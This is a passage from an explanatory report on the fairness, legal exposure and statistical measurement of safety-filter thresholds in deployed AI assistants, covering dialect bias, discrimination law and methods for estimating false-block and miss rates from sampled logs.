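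A threshold based on race would also adjust for the wrong trait. If dialect inflates the score, the adjustment should apply to anyone who writes African American English, including white users, and not to Black users who write standard English. A classifier trained to interpret the dialect correctly would remove the inflation without recording anyone's race.

### Unequal rates under an equal standard

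Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to equalising error rates at all. In their view, a fair system estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies the same threshold to everyone. Error rates will still differ if one group has more people just above the threshold, so a difference in error rates doesn't show that the system held anyone to a different standard.

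Suppose 10% of ambiguous messages about opioids are harmful, and all other messages are plainly legitimate. Ambiguous messages make up 20 of every 1,000 messages from most patients, but 60 of every 1,000 from patients with chronic pain. A filter that flags every ambiguous message has a precision of 10% and a recall of 100% for both groups, but its false positive rate is 1.8% for most patients and 5.4% for those with chronic pain. To lower the 5.4% to 1.8% without changing the threshold for other patients, the filter would have to let through two thirds of the ambiguous messages from patients with chronic pain, including two thirds of the harmful ones. If the harm is overdose, those patients would get more of their questions answered but would be less protected from overdosing.

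Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point with the COMPAS data, in which 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. If 25% were the right threshold for detaining someone, the least harmful thresholds that equalise false positive rates would be 17% for one group and 31% for the other. (The 2018 version assigns the lower threshold to black defendants, but its explanation of who would be harmed makes sense only if the thresholds are swapped.) Some people would then be detained, and others released, because the threshold for their group was wrong.

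They also show that a false positive rate can fall because predictions get worse. Their risk model ranked defendants by risk about equally well within the black and white groups. When they made the scores of black defendants less accurate, the two groups' false positive rates became equal only once those scores were barely better than random. A vendor that reports equal false positive rates should therefore also report recall for each group.

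This objection is strong when the scores are accurate probabilities of a real event, but Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves call bias in the labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Reoffending is a real event, even if arrest records measure it badly, whereas whether a message is offensive is usually a paid worker's opinion. Sap and colleagues found that those opinions changed when the workers knew the dialect. A classifier trained on biased labels may look perfectly calibrated when tested against them, so a calibration check would not reveal the bias.

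A classifier can also be calibrated even though it uses too little information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by their postcode. Its scores could be calibrated, yet it would reject creditworthy people because their neighbours default. A filter that gave every message containing a drug's name the same score could treat pain patients much the same way.

Biased labels also weaken the case for equal error rates, because the measured rates depend on the labels. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity* (2023) reports that measures of group disparity are sensitive to labelling errors in both training and test data, so the true gap may be larger or smaller than the measured one. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) reanalyses COMPAS on the assumption that white defendants reoffended as often as black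 defendants appeared to. Under most of the scenarios it considers, the disparities would be greater than those observed. A service that finds a gap should therefore have people who know the dialect recheck the labels before it changes a threshold.

### Remedies that need no group label in use

Paired tests can show whether a gap comes from the classifier. A tester writes the same legitimate question in two dialects and compares the scores, then does the same for harmful messages. Both versions mean the same thing, so they carry the same risk and the base rates are equal by design. Neither the impossibility results nor Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection can then explain a consistent difference in scores. Kim and colleagues tested image filters this way, so the gaps they found are faults in the filters unless the rewriting changed the meaning. Native speakers should write or check the pairs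 to prevent such changes. A paired test can't show how many users a fault affects, nor can it correct the fault.

Better training data can fix the fault, and it is the only one of these remedies that can reduce false blocks and misses together. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a small share of dialect text in the training data closed most of the gap. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) found in simulations that the conflict between equal standards and equal error rates also shrinks as a classifier becomes more accurate. But most deployers can only ask their vendor to make this change or buy from a vendor that already has.

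A deployer can usually cap the false positive rate of the worst-affected group on its own. It raises the single threshold until every group in its test sample is below the cap, so it needs group labels for the sample but not for users. Unlike a requirement for equal rates, a cap can't be met by blocking more people in the better-treated group. Raising the threshold also causes more misses. In the table above, a 1% cap lowers group A's recall from 80% to 63%, and the cost rule can help decide whether that is worthwhile. Developers can apply a similar idea in training. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention a method by Hashimoto and colleagues that limits the worst error for arbitrary groups.

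A softer response to flags doesn't change the gap in flag rates between groups, but it reduces the harm the gap does. Chouldechova analyses a policy with a light penalty for people rated low-risk and a heavy one for those rated high-risk. The gap between two groups' average penalties equals the heavy penalty minus the light one, multiplied by the difference in the groups' chances of a high-risk rating. In the earlier example, a strict setting flagged 2% of group A's legitimate messages and 6% of group B's. If a soft response does one-fiftieth as much harm to a user as a block, that 4-point gap does as much harm as a 0.08-point gap in blocks. Where a flag brings help that people want, the group with more flags may be better off.

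For a service that can't retrain its classifier, the most practical combination is to run paired tests, cap the worst group's rate of blocks and use a soft response for scores below the blocking threshold. The cap should apply only to blocks, because a cap on all flags would also limit soft responses, such as crisis information, that do little harm.

### Discrimination law in the United States

A legal claim about a filter would usually concern disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Federal agencies in the United States have largely stopped enforcing such claims, as an executive order directed in April 2025. That December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes.

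The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also removed the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations in July 2026, with immediate effect. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, alongside other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. It could therefore still question a hospital that knew its filter blocked one group far more often and did nothing. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI. The change therefore leaves them with effectively no remedy for disparate impact under that law.

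Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act separately prohibits discrimination in health care. AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the regulation that covers software. Health providers and insurers subject to it must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patient care. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

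A court has struck down parts of the Section 1557 rule that concern gender identity. The rule's software provision is not among the struck-down parts listed in the Federal Register (2026), and HHS said in June that core protections remain in effect. It is less certain how far the provision still covers unintended racial disparities, because Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI.

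Whether the provision covers a safety classifier depends on what the classifier does. *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, a guide from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, describes the definition as intentionally broad but says it excludes tools unrelated to clinical decisions, such as those for scheduling. It probably covers a self-harm score used to decide who sees a nurse, but not a filter that only blocks abuse. Even if a classifier is covered, the duty to identify and reduce risks may not apply, because the classifier receives text and has no input that measures race. Leaving out race supposedly makes a classifier fair, but it could also exempt the classifier from this duty.

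In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants to statements of intent to discriminate. Customers would now find it harder to challenge a refusal that merely left them with a bad impression.

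Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the rule took effect on 21 July. Fair-housing groups and others had sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. A second lawsuit followed on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Other laws still matter to lenders. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court has interpreted the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, to allow disparate-impact claims. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* adds that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules. But lending law would cover only some of what a bank's assistant blocks, because a question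 about a stolen debit card, for example, isn't an application for credit.

Setting separate thresholds by race has also become legally riskier. HHS deleted a provision that let organisations it funds give special consideration to race to reach groups they served inadequately, and the CFPB barred for-profit lenders from using race or sex as a criterion in special credit programmes. A hospital or bank that gave Black users a more lenient threshold would invite a claim of intentional discrimination.

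### Discrimination law in the EU and the UK

European law still covers unintended discrimination. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 applies to health care, social security and services offered to the public. A neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Preventing harm is a legitimate aim, but it is harder to show that a strict threshold is necessary, because a moderate one may catch most of the same harm with far fewer false blocks.

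The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to an essential service in its 2015 *CHEZ* judgment. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters at least six metres above the ground throughout a mainly Roma district because some people tampered with them. Meters elsewhere were at normal height. The court left the final decision to the Bulgarian courts but required them to consider whether less burdensome measures would work and whether the harm to all the district's residents was out of proportion to the aim.

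EU data protection law prohibits processing data that reveals ethnic origin, with limited exceptions, so inferring a user's ethnicity from dialect to choose a threshold would be hard to justify. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. That helps with testing but doesn't authorise a separate threshold for each ethnic group.

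In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 contains a similar test for indirect discrimination and applies it to service providers and public functions. Treating someone less favourably because of race is direct discrimination, which a service can't justify with a good aim. The Act does permit some proportionate measures to overcome a group's disadvantage, and a race-based threshold would have to fit within that exception.

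Public bodies also have a duty to consider how their policies affect equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to check the software for racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. A benefits office that relies on a vendor's assurance about its filter could breach the duty in the same way.

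## Measuring error rates in a live service

A service can use its own data to choose a setting, which contradicts the sixth premise in the case for the strictest setting, that a service has nothing better to go on than a default. The vendor has tested its settings on far more data than a benefits office could label, but those tests don't show how often the filter is wrong about the office's own claimants. By labelling a few hundred flags, the office can estimate how many people the filter wrongly blocks. Estimating how much harm the filter misses is much harder, and many services will get only a rough estimate.

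### What the logs leave out

A typical log records each message's score and whether the system blocked it. If blocks double in a month, more people may be sending harmful messages, or a rule change may have prompted many legitimate questions that resemble harmful ones. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. They warn that block rates "are not themselves estimates" of either error rate.

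The log is even less informative about misses, because nobody reads the messages that the filter let through. It is also a poor measure of demand, because some blocked people leave while others reword the same question and send it several times.

Medical researchers use the term "verification bias" for the lack of follow-up on negative results. Doctors usually biopsy only the patients whose screening test was abnormal, so they seldom learn whether the others had the disease. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients.

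| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, an apparent recall of 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represent 400 such patients, so the 5 cases among them suggest about 50 in all. The same adjustment raises the 50 cases with abnormal scans to 67, so the corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%. This correction comes from the statisticians Begg and Greenes. An operator who reviews only flagged messages is worse off than these doctors, because every harmful message the operator finds is one the filter caught, so recall always appears to be 100%.

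A related problem is selective labels, which Lakkaraju and colleagues described in 2017 using bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court can't observe whether he would have missed his trial date. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve. The problem is milder for a text filter, because a labeller can still read a blocked message and decide whether it was harmful. But the service can't see what the assistant would have answered or what the person would have done next.

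### Drawing and labelling a sample

A service can correct for verification bias by labelling some messages from every part of the score range.

1. Write the labelling policy first. It should say what the filter ought to flag and settle the hard cases before anyone sees results. Pal and colleagues tested their filter on messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one. Its false positive rate was 3.6% if the policy said to block such messages and 17.1% if it said to allow them, although the filter's decisions were identical.

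2. Divide a period's traffic into bands by score, with a boundary at each threshold under consideration. Amazon has an interface that makes this possible. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and blocks nothing. If a vendor reveals only levels, the levels can serve as bands.

3. Draw messages at random within each band and record the sampling rate. The rate can be high in small bands where harm is likely, and low in the huge band of harmless-looking messages.

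4. Hide the score and the filter's decision from the labellers. *Owner-Harm* (2026) reports 157 cases that a new safety system caught and an older one had allowed, and says that manual review of a sample confirmed them. But the reviewer had developed the new system and knew its verdicts, and the paper itself warns of confirmation bias.

5. Weight the labels back. If labellers read one message in 25 from a band, each label counts for 25 messages.

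6. Report an interval with every estimate, because a few harmful messages more or less can change the result greatly.

For the fifth step, suppose a band contains N messages, of which labellers read n and judge x harmful. The estimated number of harmful messages in the band is H = N × x / n. Adding up the bands gives all three rates:

precision = sum of H over flagged bands / sum of N over flagged bands

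recall = sum of H over flagged bands / sum of H over all bands

false positive rate = sum of (N − H) over flagged bands / sum of (N − H) over all bands

The next table applies this to the health service's million messages at the strict setting. The sample results and the division of the unflagged messages are invented.

| Band | Messages | Labelled | Found harmful | Each label counts for | Estimated harmful |
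|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the moderate threshold | 2,399 | 600 | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Between the moderate and strict thresholds | 18,066 | 1,807 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| The 50,000 next-highest scores | 50,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| All lower scores | 929,535 | 2,000 | 0 | 465 | 0 |

At the strict setting, the estimates are 2.3% for precision (480 of 20,465), 95% for recall (480 of 505) and 2.0% for the false positive rate. The same labels give an estimated recall of 79% at the moderate setting. Labelling takes about 210 hours at two minutes a message.

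Without the weights, the false positive rate in this sample would come out far too high, at 37%, because the service deliberately labelled so many flags. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which concerns image classifiers, nevertheless used unweighted samples because the weight on the lowest band would be extremely large. Unweighted samples can help to compare two classifiers on the same images, but they don't show how many people a filter blocks.

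An office that wants to measure only false blocks can do much less work. If it labels 400 random flags from the strict setting and finds 9 harmful, precision is probably between 1% and 4%. The office already knows how many messages the filter flagged, and nearly all of those flags are false. As long as misses are a tiny share of traffic, the false positive rate must therefore be between about 1.96% and 2.03%. The labeling takes about 13 hours, which weakens the claim that a small office has no way to check a default.

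### Why recall is the hard part

The 95% recall in the table happens to be correct, but the sample barely supports it. If the service had drawn 2,000 of its 979,535 unflagged messages at random, it would have had a 95% chance of finding none of the 25 harmful ones.

When a random sample of n messages contains no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful messages could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 2,000 from 980,000 messages that the filter let through, that limit is 0.15%, or about 1,470 missed harmful messages. If the filter caught 475 harmful messages, recall could be as low as 24%. A single harmful message in the sample would represent 490 in the full set and lower estimated recall from 100% to 49%.

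Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in screening tests. In their example, finding one missed case instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans raises corrected recall from 77% to 87%. They also re-examined a real study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening, which had reported a corrected recall of 100%. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

A larger random sample is rarely a practical solution. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates that measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 labels. By the same formula, measuring the health service's miss rate would take about 3.8 million labels, nearly four times the number of messages the service received.

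Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps if that is where the misses are. Suppose the service takes all 2,000 messages it labels from the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages and again finds nothing harmful. That band then contains at most about 75 misses, so recall is at least 86% if no harmful message scored lower.

This assumption fails when the classifier doesn't recognise a kind of harm at all. Azure's filters caught none of the harmful financial texts in Kang and colleagues' tests, and such texts may score as low as a question about opening hours. The 2,000 labels from the lowest band in the table are only a weak check for this. Even if none of them turns up anything harmful, the band could still contain about 1,390 misses, which would put recall near 25%.

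Standard software can understate this uncertainty. The usual variance formula multiplies a band's estimated rate of harm by one minus that rate, so a band with no harmful labels adds nothing to the width of the interval. For such bands, the service should use the 3/n limit instead.

*Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025) describes a real search of this size for hate crimes in police reports. Among 4,964 reports that a model had flagged and the police had not, people read 200 and judged 104 to be hate crimes. They also read 200 of the 1,458,798 reports that neither the model nor the police had flagged, favouring those with higher scores, and found no hate crimes. The paper estimates the model's F1 at 0.80, plus or minus 0.02. That range seems too narrow, because a sample of 200 provides little information about 1.5 million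 reports.

Wei and colleagues point out that the model that sorts messages into bands need not be the one under test. A second classifier trained on different data can improve the search, because it may give high scores to messages that the filter missed. If it sorts poorly, it wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide what is harmful.

One recommended method is to label a small pilot sample in each score band, then add labels where the pilot results vary most. In a simulation with news-site comments, the best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling. On six Reddit forums, the saving was 15% to 42%. However, personal attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of the visible comments on those forums, which was common enough for the pilot samples to include some. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a classifier for paragraphs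 about wages and found that sampling by score cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

Comparing two settings is easier than measuring the recall of either, because the messages that both let through don't affect the difference. The service needs to label only messages that score between the two thresholds. If it reads 5,000 of the 18,066 messages between the moderate and strict thresholds and finds 21 harmful, the strict setting catches between about 47 and 116 extra harmful messages. That means roughly 155 to 385 false blocks per extra catch, a range that includes the true figure of 240.

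### Estimating the base rate from flags

A service without labels from its low-scoring messages can still estimate its base rate if it knows the classifier's error rates from elsewhere. Flags come from harmful messages at the rate of recall and from legitimate ones at the false positive rate. Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

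base rate = (share of messages flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

At the strict setting, the filter flags 2.0465% of messages. With a false positive rate of 2% and a recall of 95%, the formula gives the correct base rate of 0.05%. Using a false positive rate of 1.9% instead would give 0.16%, about three times the true rate, and using 2.1% would give −0.06%, which is impossible.

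*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows the same sensitivity in a survey of HIV among pregnant women in East Africa. A rapid test was positive for 5.3% of the women. Correcting for the test's errors gave an estimated prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the test's false positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

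The formula also requires error rates that hold for the service's own messages, and a vendor's test set gives little assurance that they do. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original confidence interval performs poorly, while several alternatives treat the error rates as known exactly. If harm is as rare as in the running example, the correction is useful mainly as a warning when its result is negative.

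### Samples for each group

Comparing groups takes more labels because each group needs its own sample. According to Wei and colleagues' figures, a service needs about 9,500 legitimate messages from each group to measure a 1% false positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points. Measuring a 0.2% rate with the same relative accuracy takes about 48,000 per group.

Larger gaps take fewer messages to detect. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of one group's messages and 3.4% of another's, a service that checks about 600 legitimate messages from each group would detect the difference four times out of five. A service needs fewer labels if it knows every user's group, as it may from a language setting, because it can count each group's flags in the logs and label only a sample of them. This doesn't work for dialect, which the service usually learns only when somebody reads the message.

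Most services cannot realistically compare recall between groups. A group that sends a tenth of the health service's messages would send about 50 harmful ones per million the service receives, and the classifier would catch nearly all of them, leaving too few misses to compare. Paired tests, which present the same messages in two dialects, are a more realistic way to look for unequal miss rates.

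### Disagreement among labellers

Labelling mistakes distort estimated recall most when harmful messages are rare. If labellers wrongly call one legitimate message in 1,000 harmful, they will add about 980 false misses to the health service's 25 real ones, lowering estimated recall from 95% to 32%. A second person should therefore check every unflagged message that the first labeller calls harmful, along with a sample of those labelled legitimate.

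Some disagreements between labellers are about the policy, and more careful reading won't resolve them. In the news-site comments that Wei and colleagues used, at least ten people judged each comment, and 5.9% of comments counted as toxic when half of the judges had to agree. Requiring more judges to agree lowers that share and so changes the filter's measured recall. The service should fix its agreement rule in advance and also report results under a second rule, to show how much they depend on the choice. For messages about medicines or benefits, the labellers should include someone who knows the subject.

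### Using a model to label

A language model can label far more messages than people can, but at that scale even a small error rate is a serious problem. The automated reviewer used to audit Ash wrongly flagged 0.8% of safe conversations. If it had the same error rate on single messages, it would mark about 7,800 of the health service's legitimate unflagged messages as harmful. A model is more useful for choosing which messages people should read.

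Statistical corrections can help when the harm is more common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct the rate of harm estimated from a model's labels, taking the model's error rates from a smaller human-labelled set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that this correction becomes unstable when the model is only slightly better than chance. It also considers PPI++, which starts from the rate of harm in the human-labelled set and adjusts it by the difference between the model's rates on that set and on the full sample. PPI++ adjusts less when the model's labels are uninformative.

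The model also needs categories that match the policy. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined automated checks on a deployed ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects but the automated gate failed none of the conversations, and no correction can recover an error rate from a check that never flags anything. In a larger batch, the model noted 114 problems with order confirmations or cart contents. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the problems under brand voice. The gate didn't use those scores anyway, because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

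Having clinicians review flagged messages while a model labels the rest would also be a mistake. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test's recall look higher and its false positive rate look lower than they are. Pal and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having a stronger model judge production messages without seeing the filter's decision. Reviewers then judge the cases where the model and filter disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

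### Shadow running

In shadow running, a classifier scores live messages but the system takes no action on the scores. Nobody leaves or rewords a question because of the classifier, so the messages reflect how people normally write. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has an option to record detections without blocking, which suits this purpose. The option also reports the filter's confidence, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

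Azure can also report the severity of text that it doesn't block, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*. Running its filters without blocking any text is harder, because only "managed customers" can apply for full control of the filters and Microsoft is not accepting new managed customers. A deployer can instead block only high-severity text and record the rest.

If a service has no other filter, running its classifier only in shadow would leave users unprotected, so it is safer to keep the current setting in force and run a stricter one in shadow. The scores still need labels to measure error rates. In *Owner-Harm*, the new system ran in shadow beside the old one for 11 days and agreed with it on 99.47% of 30,204 calls, but this agreement rate does not measure harm that both systems allowed.

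### Appeals and repeated attempts

Appeals identify only the false blocks that people challenge. If 1% of the people behind the health service's 19,990 false blocks appealed and won, the service would learn of about 200 errors. These are good examples for improving the labelling policy, but they don't give an error rate, because most people never appeal. Those who do are likely to be more confident and better at writing, so a group with few appeals may have more false blocks than other groups. Appeals also don't reveal misses, since people have no reason to appeal when the filter lets their message through.

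Repeated attempts are more common and harder to interpret. A patient whose question about tablets was blocked will reword it, and so will someone trying to get past the filter. The reworded message often makes the person's purpose clearer, which can help labellers judge an ambiguous original. They should label the original before seeing the retry, using only the earlier conversation, because the retry shows that the filter blocked the original.

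### Letting some flagged messages through

Payment companies deliberately allow some transactions that they would normally block. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how Stripe does this. In his example, 100,000 of a million transactions score above the blocking threshold, and the company lets a random 5% of them proceed. Of these 5,000 transactions, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each represents 20 because the sample was 5%, so the filter would have caught about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold, which gives a recall of 89%.

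A better version lets through many transactions just above the threshold and almost none with the highest scores. The company then weights each released transaction by one divided by its chance of release. It can set a budget for the fraud losses it knowingly accepts, such as $10,000 a month.

Fraud teams need this method because they usually learn that a payment was fraudulent only after it goes through and the cardholder disputes it. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) describes such control groups as costly and proposes a statistical substitute. A safety filter needs the method less because people can label a blocked message by reading it. To learn what the assistant would have answered, the service can generate the reply and label it without sending it.

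In the running example, releasing a random 5% of the messages flagged at the strict setting would spare about 1,000 people a false block and let through about 24 harmful messages. This could be a reasonable experiment for rude language. For requests about lethal doses or for help with defrauding a pensioner, it would be unethical even with a limit on how many messages are released, because the harm could be irreversible and would fall on someone who never agreed to the risk.

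A service could still randomly assign users to one of two protective responses, such as a refusal with a crisis number or a restricted answer with the same number, and compare the results. That would be justifiable if experts didn't know which response was better. It would need ethical review and a rule for stopping early, as a medical trial does.

### Reading people's health and money problems

All these methods except the simplest log counts require someone to read messages that people may have thought were private. Microsoft says it doesn't store prompts or replies for content filtering, so an operator on Azure who wants a sample has to store one. EU data protection law also requires a specific legal ground for processing health information.

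Sampling by score reduces the number of labels needed, so reviewers read fewer people's messages. According to Pal and colleagues, Uber samples and redacts or minimises the text it keeps, restricts access to it and deletes it after a fixed period. A health service should replace names and account numbers but leave drug names and doses, since the label may depend on them. After labelling, it can delete the text and keep only the label, the score and the sampling rate, which are enough to estimate the error rates.

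Labellers who read unflagged messages will occasionally find someone in danger whom the filter missed. The service needs to decide beforehand who will contact that person and how quickly, and labellers have to read the sample soon enough for contact to help. The service must also be able to trace a redacted message back to its sender until the review is finished.

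## Choosing a threshold from deployment data and keeping it valid

Once a service has estimated its error rates, it can compare settings by the errors each one adds and prevents. In the health service's example, the service estimated from 5,000 labels between the two thresholds that the strict setting makes roughly 155 to 385 extra false blocks for each extra miss it prevents. Managers who think a miss is 50 times as bad as a false block can therefore keep the moderate setting, and those who think it is 1,000 times as bad can choose the strict one. More labelling would help them decide only if they think a miss is between 155 and 385 times as bad.

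Managers who can't agree on a ratio can instead set a false positive budget, which limits the share of legitimate messages the filter may block. The service's own messages then determine the threshold.

### From a budget to a threshold

The service collects the scores of n legitimate messages and sorts them from lowest to highest. For a budget of α, it finds the score at this rank, rounding up:

rank = ceil((n + 1)(1 − α))

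The filter flags every message that scores above the threshold. With 1,000 sampled messages and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the 991st-lowest score, which leaves nine of the sampled messages above it.

The formula uses n + 1 because 1,000 sorted scores leave 1,001 gaps, counting the two ends, and a new legitimate message's score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Ten gaps lie above the 991st score, so the chance of a false flag is 10/1,001, just under 1%.

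That 1% is an average over all the samples the service might have drawn. The true false positive rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, and it falls between 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of samples. On the health service's million messages, that range is about 5,000 to 17,000 false blocks. A sample of 10,000 would cut the standard deviation to 0.1 percentage points.

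Only the highest-scoring messages affect the threshold, so the method needs few labels. A random sample of 1,000 of the health service's messages would contain 0.5 harmful messages on average. Staff can sort the sample by score without reading it, check the 30 highest-scoring messages, discard any harmful ones and find the tenth-highest score among the rest. At two minutes a message, the check takes an hour.

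This check matters more where harm is common. If 1% of messages are harmful, about ten of the 1,000 would be harmful, and most of those would rank near the top. A service that counted them as legitimate would set the threshold so high that it flagged almost no legitimate messages and missed many harmful ones. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) analyses this kind of labelling error, which keeps the false positive rate needlessly far below the budget. It corrects for the error by setting the threshold at a lower rank.

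### Limiting the chance of going over budget

The rank rule meets the budget on average, but in the example about 46% of samples would give a threshold that exceeds it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) shows the problem with a similar rule. For each of 1,000 simulated datasets, the rule chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the legitimate examples in that dataset. The true rate was below 5% for only about half of those thresholds.

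Neyman-Pearson classification limits one kind of error and then makes the other as small as possible. In the version by Tong and colleagues, the user also chooses δ, the acceptable chance of going over budget. For a threshold at rank k, that chance is at most

the sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The service uses the lowest rank that brings the sum down to δ or less. With 1,000 messages, a 1% budget and a δ of 5%, this is rank 996. That threshold exceeds the budget only if four or fewer of the sampled messages came from the highest-scoring 1% of legitimate traffic, when ten would be typical. The chance of that is about 3%.

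| Legitimate messages in the sample | Rank that meets 1% on average | Rank that meets 1% with 95% confidence | Average false positive rate at the second rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 297 | 299 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 991 | 996 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 9,901 | 9,917 | 0.84% |

The 95% guarantee for a 1% budget needs a sample of at least 299. Smaller samples need a wider safety margin, which lowers recall. If the health service's scores follow normal distributions that fit both of its settings, moving from a 1% false-block rate to 0.5% would avoid about 5,000 false blocks and add about 23 misses per million messages. A larger sample would prevent most of those added misses.

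Deployers who see only three or four levels can count how many of the sampled legitimate messages each level flags. If a level flags four or fewer of 1,000 messages, its false-alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Checking several levels needs no correction for multiple comparisons, as long as each stricter level flags everything the looser ones do.

Conformal risk control is a related method that limits the average of any bounded loss that never grows as the filter becomes more lenient. If every false block counts as 1, the method gives rank 991 again, so its guarantee is the weaker one that holds on average. But it also lets a service count a blocked question about medicine as 1 and one about appointments as 0.1.

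Both methods require a sample of messages that the classifier was not trained on. Conformal risk control also assumes that the sampled and future messages are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. Tong and colleagues assume that messages are independent draws from one distribution. A random sample of October's traffic comes close to meeting either assumption for the rest of October, but a sample from a single afternoon may not. Neither guarantee extends to November if people start asking different questions.

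A change in the amount of harm does not by itself push the false positive rate over its limit, because that rate depends only on how legitimate messages score. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) compares two thresholds when positive cases become twice as common as negative ones. The threshold chosen to minimise total errors moved, and its false positive rate reached 25.7%. The Neyman-Pearson threshold, which is set to limit false positives, kept the rate at 5%.

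The budget limits the average false-alarm rate across all legitimate messages, so a filter can block no more than 1% of them overall and still block a third of legitimate questions about opioids. To cap the rate for the worst-affected group, a service can apply the rule to a sample from each group and use the highest of the resulting thresholds.

The same method can limit how many harmful messages the filter misses if the service ranks harmful messages instead. The service needs at least 59 of them to promise with 95% confidence that the filter misses no more than 5% of harmful messages. They have to be a random sample of all the harmful messages people send, including those that score low, and finding the low-scoring ones is the hard part of measuring recall.

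### The same threshold on other people's messages

A threshold's false-alarm rate can change just because different people are writing the messages. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds for seven safety monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless messages from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M messages flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat messages.

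Karne had applied the same filters to both collections, and both came from people using general-purpose chatbots. But English made up 46% of the first and 79% of the second, and 28% of the messages in the second contained placeholders for personal details. The study doesn't show which difference mattered.

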